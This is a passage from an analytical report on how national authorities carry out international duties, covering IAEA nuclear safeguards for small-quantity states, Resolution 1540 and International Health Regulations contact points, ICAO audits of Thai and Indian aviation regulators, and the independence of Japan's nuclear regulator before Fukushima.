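Most states with safeguards agreements have no enrichment plant or fuel factory, and many have no nuclear material beyond small amounts in places such as hospitals and universities. A state whose nuclear material is below certain limits can conclude a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the detailed safeguards procedures. At the end of June 2025, 99 states had one in force, just over half of the 191 with safeguards agreements.

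These states still need an SSAC because the protocol leaves paragraph 7 in force, but the system can be much simpler because the protocol suspends the detailed list in paragraph 32. In a country with only a few holders, an adequate system might consist of a legal duty to report, a register of who holds what, controls on imports and exports, and an official who keeps the register up to date and responds to the IAEA.

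Requiring even this much is justified because a state qualifies for the protocol only while its holdings stay below the limits, and a government that keeps no records cannot know whether they do.

The original version of the protocol, from 1971, suspends the state's duty to send the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material and the IAEA's right to verify in the country. In 2005 the Board approved a revised version that restores both. Under the revised version, a state must also supply early design information if it plans a nuclear facility, and a state with an existing or planned facility cannot have the protocol. Routine inspections remain suspended, but the IAEA can carry out others, including special inspections when it considers the information it has inadequate.

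States that already had the old text must each agree to the new one in an exchange of letters with the IAEA, because the Board could not impose it on them. Some have still not agreed after more than twenty years.

For 2024 the IAEA drew safeguards conclusions, its yearly findings on whether nuclear material remained in peaceful use, for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. The remaining 15 all had the original protocol. The IAEA had no initial report from these states and no right to inspect them, and after so many years it was no longer willing to draw a conclusion on that basis. It was not accusing any of them of wrongdoing. Some may well have kept good registers, but outsiders have no sound basis for confidence in a national system they cannot check.

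The group is shrinking slowly. In the year to June 2025, Cyprus, Mongolia, Oman, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia adopted the revised text. Saudi Arabia gave up its protocol and so took on the full set of procedures. That left 13 states with the original version. In its statement on the results for 2025, the EU confirmed that the IAEA still could not draw conclusions for these states, but did not say how many there were.

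Losing a safeguards conclusion is a fairly mild penalty. The state joins a short and embarrassing list but remains in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a government with no nuclear industry may not care very much. The six changes in a single year suggest that persistent pressure can still work, although the IAEA was also offering advice and help with the paperwork, which may explain some of the changes.

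New states continue to take on the duty to account for nuclear material. Guinea and Somalia brought their safeguards agreements into force in 2026, and the Board had approved a revised small quantities protocol for Somalia. Somalia still had no chemical weapons authority when the OPCW last reported, and it now has to maintain a national system for nuclear material as well.

### How the IAEA assesses and builds national systems

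A government can ask the IAEA Safeguards and SSAC Advisory Service (ISSAS) to review its system. Guidelines from the IAEA (2021) describe the review as a peer review, not an inspection. Preparation takes six to nine months. A team of IAEA staff and outside experts then spends three to seven working days in the country and writes a report for the government, with recommendations that can form the basis of an action plan.

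The review covers the law, accounting and reporting, trade controls, information systems, national inspections, resources, recruitment and training. The team can also examine the system at individual sites to compare official procedures with what operators do.

Few states have used the service. The IAEA carried out 24 missions in 23 countries between the start of the service in 2004 and the publication of the guidelines in October 2021, fewer than two a year. It carried out two more, in Bolivia and Cameroon, in the year to June 2025. States must request a mission, so the countries that have had one are not a representative sample. Some governments may not ask because they are reluctant to have experts document failings they already know about, or because they don't know their systems are failing.

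Bolivia and Cameroon were taking part in COMPASS, the IAEA's programme of longer-term help for national systems. After a pilot phase that ended in 2023, the IAEA started a new cycle in January 2024 with Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana. By June 2025, the European Commission and 17 countries, including Japan, Russia and the United States, were supporting it. The IAEA counts 20 activities in the year to June 2025, including two joint reviews of safeguards regulations, two national training courses and a mock inspection.

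This help is intensive, with 18 partners for four recipients, and the IAEA could not easily extend it to every state with a weak authority. The agency also provides more general training, which reached over 358 experts from 147 states in the same year. That is two or three people per country on average, enough to make a real difference in a small office if they stay in their jobs.

The IAEA's report lists what COMPASS delivered but does not show whether the four countries' accounts improved. The IAEA could test this fairly with the criteria in paragraph 81(b), by comparing how promptly each country reported, and how well its figures agreed with inspection results, before and after the programme. It probably has much of the necessary information, because it already uses a questionnaire to help assess how well national systems and authorities perform and where they need help.

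The IAEA's annual report does not include a count of states that lack a working SRA. The closest figure is the number of states that had joined the secure website for sending reports, which was 127 by the end of June 2025. This is a weak indicator of capability, because a capable authority may still send its reports by post, and a state that has joined may have little capacity beyond access to the site. Readers can look up in the OPCW's yearly overview whether a country has a complete chemical weapons law, but they generally cannot find out how well its nuclear accounting office works.

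## Points of contact under Resolution 1540 and the International Health Regulations

Two other international regimes initially called for little more than a point of contact. Resolution 1540 aims to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, and the International Health Regulations deal with the international spread of disease. In 2024 governments decided that a point of contact was not enough for the Regulations.

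### A binding duty with a voluntary contact

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted on 28 April 2004, obliges every state to maintain domestic controls that stop terrorists and other non-state actors from getting nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, the means of delivering them, or related materials. The required measures include security for the materials, border checks and export controls. The Council acted under the part of the UN Charter that lets it bind all members, so the resolution applies to all of them without ratification, and none can opt out. Having a national authority therefore could not be made a condition of joining.

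Resolution 1540 requires states to adopt the controls but does not require them to name a point of contact. The 1540 Committee, a body of Security Council members that oversees the resolution, only encourages states to name one, as Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) explains. Gahlaut (2022), in the Stimson Center study *1540 Points of Contact (POCs)*, traces the request to three later resolutions. In 2008, Resolution 1810 called upon states to give the Committee a point of contact "for assistance" by 25 June. In 2011, Resolution 1977 repeated the call with a deadline of 31 August. In 2016, Resolution 2325 widened the contact's subject from assistance to Resolution 1540 as a whole, but it only "encourages" states to name one and sets no deadline.

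By August 2020, twelve years after the first request, 123 of the UN's 193 members had named a contact. The count reached 134 a year later and 157 by March 2026. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025) reports that nine states named their first contact in 2024, when the Committee was urging states to do so in letters and at events. Only Bhutan did so in 2025. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, announced more first contacts in the spring of 2026 in its *1540er Issue #4* (2026), so the total is probably a little higher now.

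In March 2026, 36 states had no point of contact under Resolution 1540. Only one state has failed to name a National Authority under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Convention makes naming one a duty, and this legal difference probably explains much of the gap, though the Convention has also had seven more years to work. At least 28 of the 36 states have still sent the 1540 Committee a report on their controls, since 185 of the 193 UN member states have done so.

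### Keeping the list current

A contact is useful only while its details are correct. In August 2020, 18 of the 123 entries were incomplete, and some consisted of little more than a name or a telephone number. In July 2021, 35 states updated their details, reportedly because one government urged them to, but 20 of the 134 entries were still incomplete that August.

Governments decide for themselves when to send corrections. In 2024, 33 states updated an existing entry. The 1540 Committee's *What's New?* (2025), a log of changes to its website, lists 18 states that did so in 2025, including Qatar and Singapore, which each did so twice. The log may omit a few states, because the chair had already counted 20, including Bhutan, by mid-November in the Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025).

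That is probably too few. Only about a third of the contacts in Gahlaut's survey had held the role for more than four years. If an official typically stays four years, about 39 of the 156 entries go out of date each year, roughly twice as many as governments corrected in 2025. Entries that name an office or several people will last longer, but the list very likely includes officials who have changed jobs. Publishing the list also introduces errors. UNODA's newsletter gives Argentina and Montenegro the same contact, with the same Montenegrin job title.

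### What a 1540 contact can do

Most of the contacts in that newsletter are diplomats. Haiti's is a first secretary at its UN mission, and Albania's is a desk officer in the foreign ministry. Portugal named an adviser on defence policy, and Qatar named both a national committee on prohibited weapons and a diplomat in New York.

Gahlaut found that neither the Security Council nor the Committee had defined what points of contact should do. In practice, their roles range from a "Post Office", which forwards requests in both directions, to a "Hub", which coordinates all the country's work on the resolution. Costa Rica is an example of the larger role. Its points of contact work in the foreign ministry, which brought together more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions in April 2026, when the country was preparing a national action plan.

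The three resolutions do not give a contact power over any of those institutions. A contact who hears of a suspicious shipment can telephone the customs service, but cannot order it to hold the goods or require the exporter to produce its records unless national law allows it. The Committee cannot grant this power either, though it can write to the contact, who can then write to the ministries.

Gahlaut tried to find out how the contacts spend their time. The survey ran from March to July 2021 and went to everyone listed for the 105 states with complete details. Only 34 people replied, none of them from South or East Asia, so the percentages are rough. Gahlaut suggests that those who replied were probably more active than the rest, in which case the true picture is worse:

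- 55% spent less than a tenth of their working time on the role.
- 52% had received no briefing on Resolution 1540 when they started, and most of those never got one later.
- 61% had never received guidance on what the role included.
- A third had never taken part in a meeting of ministries on the resolution.

The last figure is the most serious, because a contact who never meets the ministries will struggle even to forward a question to the right person. The Committee in New York and its Group of Experts, which supports its work, also neglected some of the contacts. The Group had never contacted 52% of the respondents, and the Committee itself had never contacted 23%.

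Yet 65% of the respondents who had received no guidance said that its absence had not affected their performance. Gahlaut suggests that they may have been experienced officials who didn't need any, or may have had very little to do, and adds that people tend to rate themselves generously.

### Training and the 2027 review

In 2016 the Council urged the Committee to train points of contact, including through regional courses. The courses stopped for four years during the Covid-19 pandemic and resumed in 2024 with one for Africa and another for Asia and the Pacific. A three-day course for Latin America and the Caribbean followed in Panama City in December 2025, the first in that region since 2016. An official who stays in the role for four years could easily miss the only course offered. Two-thirds of Gahlaut's respondents had never used the training, but nearly all who had used it called it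 very useful.

UNODA also runs an online course, which nearly 2,000 people have taken since 2019, including academics and members of the public. It covers why the resolution exists, how it fits with the weapons treaties and where a country can get help with each kind of material. An update in May 2026 expanded its coverage of science and technology. The course is useful background for an official answering questions from other ministries, but Gahlaut noted that it did not deal directly with the point of contact's role.

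The Committee must carry out a comprehensive review of how states are implementing the resolution by December 2027. It published the procedure in December 2025 and asked governments to send updated information by the end of May 2026. The Group of Experts uses such information to fill in a matrix for each country, comparing its laws with the resolution's requirements. A good point of contact would be valuable for this work, yet 36% of Gahlaut's respondents had never worked on a matrix and another 39% had found it difficult.

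The review also depends on a small staff in New York. In March 2026 the Group of Experts had six members instead of nine, and the Committee had no chair because Council members were still negotiating who would lead the Council's committees. A British diplomat told UNODA's newsletter that the Committee had gone through six drafts of its work programme for the previous year without agreeing on one. Better national contacts would be of limited use if nobody in New York had time to write to them.

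### A focal point that must always answer

The International Health Regulations (2005) are binding rules on how countries detect, report and respond to the international spread of disease. The World Health Organization (WHO) administers them, and 197 states are parties. Article 4 requires each state to designate or establish a National IHR Focal Point, which WHO must be able to reach at all times. The focal point must be an office because no one person can always be available. States must also confirm its contact details every year, which they do not have to do for their Resolution 1540 points of contact.

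All but one of the states parties to the International Health Regulations had set up the required focal point within about five years of the Regulations taking effect, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* (Hardiman, 2012).

Under Article 4, the focal point sends urgent communications to WHO on the state's behalf, passes information from WHO to the relevant parts of government, and collects their replies. These tasks help the state meet its duty under Article 6 to notify WHO of any event that may amount to a public health emergency of international concern.

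Suppose that a provincial hospital reports a cluster of unexplained pneumonia. National officials assess it with a decision tool in Annex 2 of the Regulations. Four diseases always require notification: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) and human influenza of a new subtype. For anything else the officials ask four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
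- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the four questions in Annex 2 of the Regulations is yes, the focal point must notify WHO within 24 hours of national officials completing the assessment. A separate provision gives those officials 48 hours to assess an urgent report, but neither deadline helps if the hospital's report never reaches them.

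The focal point therefore depends on what others tell it. *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 133 of 193 focal points. Almost all received surveillance data from health agencies, but only 58% received any from agriculture, 34% from environment and 6% from energy. A focal point could learn late about an outbreak that begins on a farm, and even later about a radiation leak.

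### What focal points report about their work

The most complete evidence comes from a study commissioned by WHO. In October and November 2019, Packer, Halabi and colleagues (2021), in *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, invited all 196 focal points to answer a questionnaire and received 121 replies, 16 of them partial. The same team also held 25 in-depth interviews, which Wilson, Halabi and colleagues (2021), in *National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations*, combined with the 105 complete questionnaires.

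About 93% of the focal points surveyed were mostly or entirely familiar with their required functions, and only 4% did not know how to reach their contact at WHO. More than half (59%) had worked in the office for at least five years. They were a much stronger group than the 1540 contacts, although the two surveys asked different questions.

More than 10% nevertheless said that their country had no system to keep the focal point reachable at all times. Those countries were failing at the most basic part of the job twelve years after the Regulations took effect. About 17% lacked adequate information technology for their communications.

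The larger problem was getting permission to notify WHO. More than 35% of the focal points said that officials in other ministries or agencies had to clear a notification first. According to the interviews, other ministries might check the accuracy of the documents or weigh the harm that a notification could do. Many of these officials did not know the Regulations well. Only 55% of the focal points believed that most or all of their colleagues elsewhere in government knew how and when to involve them.

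Packer and colleagues also asked what affected timely notification. These were the shares of respondents who pointed to each factor:

| Factor | Share |
|---|---|
| Concern about how WHO would use the information | 53% |
| Uncertainty over how to report an event | 53% |
| Confidentiality of reports to WHO | 45% |
| Lack of authority to notify | 41% |
| Political challenges | 41% |
| Damage to the country's image | 40% |
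| Too little money | 34% |
| Damage to tourism or trade | 33% |
| Too few staff | 31% |
| Weak surveillance or detection | 31% |

The second row is hard to reconcile with the respondents' confidence in their own knowledge. Perhaps they knew whom to call but were less sure what to put in a report. Several of the other factors have little to do with the focal point's competence. For example, a minister worried about the tourist season may delay a notification even if the focal point's office is well run.

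Focal points must notify WHO within 24 hours of deciding that an event is notifiable. Some 69% of respondents said they usually did so within 24 to 48 hours, and 28% said they needed 48 to 72 hours. Taken literally, these answers mean that almost every focal point usually missed the deadline. Some of the 69% may simply have picked the shortest period on offer, but the 28% were clearly late.

Staffing came up more often in the interviews than the table suggests. Focal points described high turnover, absences and understaffed offices, and half of the states surveyed had no staff training plan. Shortages lower down also matter, because a focal point who is available at all hours may still have no reports to send. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (2026), a study of field epidemiologists, half of the survey respondents said that a lack of staff to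 make reports had a high impact on outbreak notification, a larger share than for any other barrier.

All of these results rest on what officials said about themselves. Seventy-five states did not answer the 2019 survey, and their focal points may be weaker than those of the states that did. Only 5% of respondents said they had ever decided not to notify a potential emergency, and one gave the reason as "maybe fear of its impact". The true figure could well be higher, since few officials will admit breaking an international rule, even anonymously. Wilson and colleagues found no evidence of intentional non-compliance, but interviewing the people responsible is not a strong way to detect it.

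### Why governments added a National IHR Authority

Three successive committees that reviewed the Regulations, starting in 2011, had already found that the focal points were slow to provide early information or lacked sufficient authority and capacity. In January 2021 the chair of a fourth review committee, on the response to Covid-19, told WHO's Executive Board that the focal points' "limited authority and status often lead to delays in notification" and called for states to empower them, through legislation where necessary. The committee also observed that the Regulations require work outside a focal point's narrow mandate, such as preparing several ministries for an emergency together.

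In response to the pandemic, WHO's members agreed by consensus on amendments on 1 June 2024. One of them created the National IHR Authority, which each state must designate or establish "to coordinate the implementation of these Regulations" within its jurisdiction, according to the text published by the Council of the EU. The focal point keeps its existing tasks and must still be reachable at all times. States must also take measures to put these arrangements into effect, changing their laws or administrative rules where appropriate.

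The amendment requires less than its title suggests. A state may name one body as both authority and focal point, or name two separate ones. The state also decides how to give the authority influence over other ministries, and the text sets no minimum staff or budget. The text also does not say that the authority may notify WHO without anyone else's consent, a power that the 2019 survey suggests many focal points lacked.

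The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. They applied to 184 of the 197 states parties when WHO presented its *Update from the World Health Organization* in 2026. Nine others were still bound by the previous version of the Regulations: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Israel, Italy, the Philippines and the United States. Governments can withdraw a rejection, so this list, and Canada's place on it in particular, may already be out of date. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia were bound by an even older version. Those four had rejected an earlier amendment that shortened the timetable for changes, so being bound by the older version did not by itself show that they had rejected the new text.

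Rejections like the American one give little evidence of what states think of the new authority, because the package also introduced more contentious measures. These were a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and provisions on fair access to medical products. Kennedy and Rubio (2025), in *Joint Statement by Secretary of Health and Human Services Robert F. Kennedy*, presented the American rejection as part of a promise "to fight for Americans in the international system". A state that rejects the package must still have a focal point under the old Article 4.

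### Whether a contact was too little

The health case is the best evidence so far that a point of contact alone can be inadequate. Nearly all governments had designated focal points, most of whom knew the rules, and the deadline was clear, yet reviewers kept finding the same delays. After a pandemic, almost all governments accepted a duty to have a second domestic function, which strongly suggests that the original arrangement had not been working well.

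This doesn't establish that a national authority would have made notification faster. Neither 2021 paper compared how fast states notify when the focal point can act alone and when it needs clearance, so the surveys show that officials regard clearance as an obstacle, but not how many hours it adds. Some of the delay also comes from motives that a national authority would share with the rest of its government, such as worry about trade.

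*Converging infectious disease threats in the post-COVID era* (2026) cites an analysis that called the amendment's new authorities a potentially transformative remedy for weak cooperation between ministries and insufficient authority to report. The paper also notes that WHO still cannot compel governments to report.

Much will depend on how governments use the freedom that Article 4 leaves them. One government could pass a law that lets its authority demand data from the agriculture ministry and notify WHO on its own judgement. Another could name its existing focal point as the authority without giving it new powers, so its officials would still need the trade ministry's permission to report an outbreak.

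## Civil aviation authorities with too few inspectors

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, audits national aviation authorities, and other governments may restrict flights by a country's airlines if its authority is inadequate. A government can therefore lose a good deal abroad by understaffing its aviation authority, whereas it rarely loses anything abroad by understaffing its chemical weapons authority or its health focal point.

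### Where the duty comes from

An airline needs a certificate from its home country's aviation authority before it can carry passengers. The authority's inspectors must first confirm that the airline can fly safely, then keep checking. Other countries largely rely on that certificate, so a passenger boarding a Thai airline's flight in Seoul may depend on the work of inspectors in Bangkok.

The duty to have a civil aviation authority comes from the annexes to the Chicago Convention of 1944, the founding treaty of international civil aviation. Annex 19 requires states to establish authorities "supported by sufficient and qualified personnel and provided with adequate financial resources". It does not set a number of inspectors, but recommends that states use a method to work out how many they need and offer pay and conditions good enough to recruit and keep them. Annex 6 requires states to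 use such a method for inspectors who oversee airlines.

A duty in an annex is somewhat weaker than one in the treaty itself, because a state can depart from an annex's standards if it notifies ICAO of the difference. ICAO's manuals explain how to set up an authority that meets the standards.

### The eight critical elements

Annex 19 divides a state's oversight of aviation safety into eight "critical elements". ICAO has audited states since 1999. Its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* gives average scores for the 159 states that had taken part in the current version of the programme.

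| Critical element | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| 2. Detailed regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| 3. Authorities, with enough staff and money | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| 4. Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| 5. Guidance and tools for inspectors | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| 6. Licensing and certification | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| 7. Continuing surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| 8. Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% |

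Auditors work through a standard list of questions. The edition they used from 2022 to 2024 had 790. A state's score is the percentage of satisfactory answers among the questions that apply to it.

The fourth element, which made the largest gain of the eight, covers the qualifications a state requires of its technical staff and the training it gives them. The duty to have enough staff falls under the third element, so a state could train its inspectors very well and still have far too few.

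Understaffing remains a serious problem. According to the same report, 45% of states do not ensure that their aviation or accident investigation authorities can attract and keep enough qualified staff, partly because airlines and other employers pay more. About 35% have no effective way to ensure that their safety authorities have enough money. In July 2026 ICAO announced that the global average across all eight elements had reached 69% in 2025, but that qualified staff was still among the three weakest areas.

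ICAO declares a "significant safety concern" when auditors find that a state is letting airlines or others operate without meeting minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk. ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* explains that this is a judgement on the state's oversight, not on any particular airline. If the government does not resolve the concern in time, ICAO puts a red flag beside the country's name on its public website.

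### Thailand's red flag

ICAO auditors examined Thailand's Department of Civil Aviation in January 2015. The trade magazine Payload Asia reported that the country met only 21 of 100 criteria. The auditors warned of a staff shortage and found a conflict of interest, because the department both regulated aviation and ran provincial airports. ch-aviation's *Skills shortage delays Thai AOC approvals* reports that Thailand scored 10.71% for its oversight of airline operations.

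In February 2015 a senior official acknowledged that ICAO had raised the same issues with the department in 2011, according to a Thai news report, *Civil aviation chief assures high safety standard* (2015). The official also pointed out that ICAO had no direct authority to ban Thai airlines from foreign airspace.

That was true, but it offered little protection. In March the department sent ICAO a plan to correct the problems, which ICAO reportedly rejected because the work would take two years. According to Payload Asia, the affair was already preventing Thai Airways from expanding its services. Thailand then missed a 90-day deadline, and ICAO published the red flag on 18 June (Bangkok Post, *ICAO red-flags Thailand's aviation safety standard*).

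In late 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also lowered Thailand's safety rating, to Category 2. Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025) gives a shortage of technical officers as one reason. Thai airlines could no longer start or expand services to the United States, or sell seats there through American partners. Some other countries, including South Korea, align their rules with the American rating (The Pattaya News, *Thailands Aviation Safety Rating Upgraded to Category 1 by FAA*, 2025), so the downgrade also limited growth on routes outside the United States.

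The Thai government had meanwhile split up the old department. From 1 October 2015, a new Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT) held the regulatory powers, a separate department ran the airports, and accident investigation moved to the transport ministry. This removed the conflict of interest ICAO had found.

The new Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT) had so few qualified inspectors that it stopped issuing certificates to new airlines while it trained more. The government asked private operators not to hire its officials away, according to Bloomberg's *Thailand adds airline inspectors as it braces for Europe outcome* (2015). Yet CAAT had to recertify every Thai airline that flew abroad, because ICAO distrusted the old certificates.

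In 2016 Thailand hired the advisory arm of Britain's aviation authority to help with the whole recertification, according to CAAT. Japanese officials helped Thailand improve its audit methods, and French officials worked with it on training inspectors.

CAAT's *How Thailand lifts the red flag status* (2017) reports that Bangkok Airways received the first new certificate on 27 February 2017, almost 17 months after the authority opened. Nine airlines had one by 1 September, when the rest had to suspend their international flights. A body that could only pass on messages would not have had the power to ground them. CAAT's willingness to use that power against its own country's airlines was probably better evidence of change than the reorganisation.

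An ICAO team returned later that month to check 33 findings, most of them about airline certification, and visited two of the recertified airlines. ICAO removed the flag on 6 October 2017, according to CAAT.

Removing the flag meant that Thailand had dealt with the most urgent danger, but it still had many problems to fix. Of the 572 findings ICAO made in 2015, 463 remained after the 2017 visit, and the country's overall score reached only 65.07% in 2019, according to CAAT's *ICAO Effective Implementation Score of Thailand increased to 65.07 after ICVM* (2019).

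The FAA did not confirm Thailand's return to Category 1 until 23 April 2025 (ch-aviation, *US FAA reinstates Thailand's IASA Category 1*, 2025), more than seven years after ICAO had removed its flag. United Airlines resumed flights to Bangkok that October after more than 11 years away. CAAT (2025) presented this as a sign of renewed confidence, but United had left before the downgrade, and the downgrade restricted Thai airlines, not American ones.

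### India's missing inspectors

India lost its American rating over a similar shortage. The FAA audited India's Directorate General of Civil Aviation in September 2013 and made 31 findings. India's Ministry of Civil Aviation told parliament that the findings concerned procedures, training and a lack of staff, "especially flight operations inspectors". These inspectors, usually experienced pilots, check how an airline flies its aircraft.

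India's civil aviation directorate had no flight operations inspectors of its own, according to DNA's *AI, Jet expansion plans hit after US safety downgrade*. The government created 75 posts and advertised them in January 2014, but the directorate had not filled any of them when the FAA downgraded India to Category 2 on 31 January. An official quoted in AIN's *US Downgrades India's Safety Oversight Rating* (2014) said this was largely because experienced candidates were scarce.

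India's aviation minister protested that the directorate had dealt with all but two of the 31 findings, but the findings were not equally important. The FAA was mainly concerned about the lack of full-time, qualified inspectors, and recruiting a team of experienced pilots takes a government much longer than correcting a manual.

The downgrade stopped Indian airlines from adding flights to the United States. United and American Airlines also ended their agreements to sell seats on Jet Airways, a large private Indian airline, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The FAA restored Category 1 on 8 April 2015, a little over 14 months after the downgrade. India had gone from having no flight operations inspectors of its own to having 75 posts for them, though these would help only once they were filled.

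### Two separate judgements

The FAA, not ICAO, downgraded India's aviation safety rating in January 2014. Both judge a country's authority against ICAO standards, but separately. ICAO audits its members with common questions and publishes their scores. The FAA decides only whether a foreign authority is good enough for that country's airlines to expand their service to the United States. Its assessment draws largely on the standards for aircraft operations and maintenance in Annex 6, as Huttler, Trock and colleagues explain in *India's Aviation Safety Rating Downgrade Could Have Cascading Effects* (2014).

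ICAO and US assessments of the same country can differ widely. India's government pointed out that its ICAO score was 79%, against a world average of 61%, and that it outscored even the United States on legislation, according to domain-b's *US to help India get back Category 1 aviation safety rating* (2014). Both that score and the US downgrade of India's safety rating could be fair, because an average over hundreds of questions can hide one very serious gap, such as a lack of flight operations inspectors in a country with good laws. ICAO now also calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to operational safety.

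According to Pierobon (2014), the American and European authorities essentially acted as watchdogs because oversight in some parts of the world was ineffective. A single government can act without waiting for others to agree, but its power depends on how much foreign airlines want to fly to its country, and the other country may respond with measures of its own. NBAA (2015), an association of business aircraft operators, reported that Indian officials imposed extra checks on American-registered aircraft after the downgrade.

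### Why lost flights worked faster than reminders

India and Thailand had both received warnings years earlier. An aviation analyst quoted in Rediff's *US regulator downgrades India's aviation safety ranking* (2014) recalled that India had avoided a downgrade in 2009 "by bringing in some temporary people". India was still short of inspectors when the FAA returned in 2013. ICAO had criticized Thailand about four years before giving it a red flag, but Thailand set up its new authority less than four months after the flag.

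Lost airline revenue is the most likely explanation. A shortage of inspectors is normally an obscure problem for a transport ministry, and airlines may even benefit from it, since fewer people check them and they can hire the best officials. Once other countries restrict their flights, airlines lose revenue, and their managers have a reason to press the government for a stronger regulator. Thai Airways' president said a European ban would hurt even more than the American downgrade, because 11 European routes brought in a third of the company's revenue.

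The order of events suggests that the threat of a penalty mattered as well as the penalty itself. India created its 75 posts before the downgrade, while the FAA was still deciding. Thailand set up its new authority before the American decision, but after the red flag and after Thai Airways had faced limits on expansion.

These are only two cases, and both countries had large airlines with foreign routes to protect. A government whose airlines hardly fly abroad would have much less to lose. The penalty also falls partly on the wrong party, since a careful airline loses the same rights as a careless one when their shared regulator is weak. And pressure can't shorten the time it takes to train an inspector. Even with foreign help and a strong incentive, Thailand needed more than two years to satisfy ICAO on the most urgent points.

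Pressure may also work best on the problems that trigger a penalty. The African Civil Aviation Commission's *Abuja Safety Targets Gaps and Implementation Status* (2026) shows that significant safety concerns in Africa fell from 15 in 2012 to three in 2025. Yet the continent's average score for resolving safety problems, the eighth element, was only 37.7%. African governments have evidently become much better at avoiding significant safety concerns, but many still struggle with the routine work of making airlines and airports correct their faults.

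### Do the audits measure safety?

A fair criticism of audits is that they reward paperwork. Several of the critical elements call for "documented" processes, and an authority can write a procedure without following it. Preparing for an audit also takes up officials' time. PA-RAST (2026), a regional safety group in the Americas, reported that some states treated audit preparation as competing with programmes that encourage staff to report safety problems voluntarily.

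Old results make the scores even harder to interpret. ICAO completed 15 audits in 2025, and at that rate it would need about 13 years to audit all 193 members. A working paper from ICAO (2026) lists North Korea's score for airport oversight as 84.25% and New Zealand's as 72.66%. North Korea's score comes from a 2008 audit and New Zealand's from a 2025 audit, so they are almost no help in judging which authority is better today.

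Accident records offer only weak support for the audits. ICAO says fatal accidents have fallen since the programme began, despite growing traffic, but it also credits better technology and other measures. Its comparison uses worldwide totals, so it cannot show whether countries with higher scores have fewer accidents. IATA, the airlines' trade association, audits individual airlines, which allows a closer comparison. In 2025 audited airlines had 0.98 accidents per million flights and others had 2.55, according to ATCNews' *IATA Releases 2025 Safety Report* (2026). But these audits examine companies rather than national authorities, and better-run airlines may be more likely to seek and pass them.

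Fatal accidents are also too rare to show how good most authorities are. The world rate in 2025 was 0.11 per million departures. At that rate, a country whose airlines made 500,000 flights a year would expect one fatal accident about every 18 years. An authority could deteriorate badly in that time without a fatal accident, which is a good reason to examine its staff and work directly, even if the method is imperfect.

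Auditors seem able to distinguish between having an aviation law and applying it. In West and Central Africa, the 2024 average score was 82.6% for aviation law but only 35.7% for resolving safety problems. Such a wide gap would be surprising if auditors simply accepted documents. The gap is not visible in the overall score, which combines the two, so the separate scores are more informative.

ICAO is trying to make the audits more practical. In *USOAP Insight*, Peytchev, Weiss and colleagues (2026) describe training for more than 110 auditors that covered how to tell whether people use a process or it merely exists. A new study group is considering audits that focus more on outcomes, and ICAO officials want to explore an age limit for audit results.

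An age limit on audit results would make sense, because authorities sometimes get worse. ICAO compared successive audits of the same states over ten years and found that scores rose in 50 cases, by about 21 points on average, and fell in 39, by about 15. Some of the falls may reflect tougher audit questions, but a good result from ten years ago is poor evidence that an authority has enough inspectors now.

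## Japan's nuclear regulator and the test of independence

A foreign auditor can count an authority's inspectors, but will find it much harder to tell whether the authority would refuse something its government or a powerful industry wants. Japan had a nuclear regulator with staff, laws and a favourable international review, but a parliamentary inquiry later found that the regulator had served the companies it was supposed to control.

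### What Article 8 asks for

Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires a regulator with adequate powers, competence, staff and money, and an effective separation between that regulator and any body "concerned with the promotion or utilization of nuclear energy". The word "utilization" extends this requirement to power companies, so a regulator needs some distance from them as well as from ministries.

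This wording leaves governments a lot of room. The IAEA treaty defines a regulatory body as "any body or bodies" with legal authority to grant licences and regulate nuclear installations, so a member may divide the work among several offices. A regulator can even report to the same minister as the officials who promote nuclear power, because the article requires separate functions but not separate ministries.

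### A regulator inside the promoting ministry

Japan joined the Convention in the 1990s. From 2001 its regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which was attached to the economy ministry's energy agency. Both the ministry and the energy agency promoted nuclear power. NISA acted on powers delegated by the economy minister, who was therefore responsible for both promotion and safety. The Nuclear Safety Commission, which was outside the ministry, checked NISA's licensing reviews and wrote safety guides, and a third organisation carried out some of the inspections.

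In June 2007, at Japan's request, ten experts from nine countries spent six days reviewing this system with IAEA staff. They interviewed officials, read Japan's self-assessment and watched an inspection. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) cites a standard that is very close to Article 8 and requires that a regulator be able to act "without pressure from interests that may conflict with safety".

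The reviewers judged NISA "effectively independent" of the energy agency. They noted that the law required the minister to put safety before promotion if the two conflicted, and suggested only that future legislation could reflect NISA's independence more clearly. They listed five high-priority matters for Japan, starting with clarifying the roles of NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission, but independence from the ministry was not among them. They also praised NISA's programme for managing its relationships as "well-structured and comprehensive".

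On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) reported that a new IAEA team wanted Japan to preserve regulatory independence and clear roles "in all circumstances", and that the IAEA had given the same advice in 2007. The 2007 team did give the same advice about clear roles, but its advice about independence was far milder.

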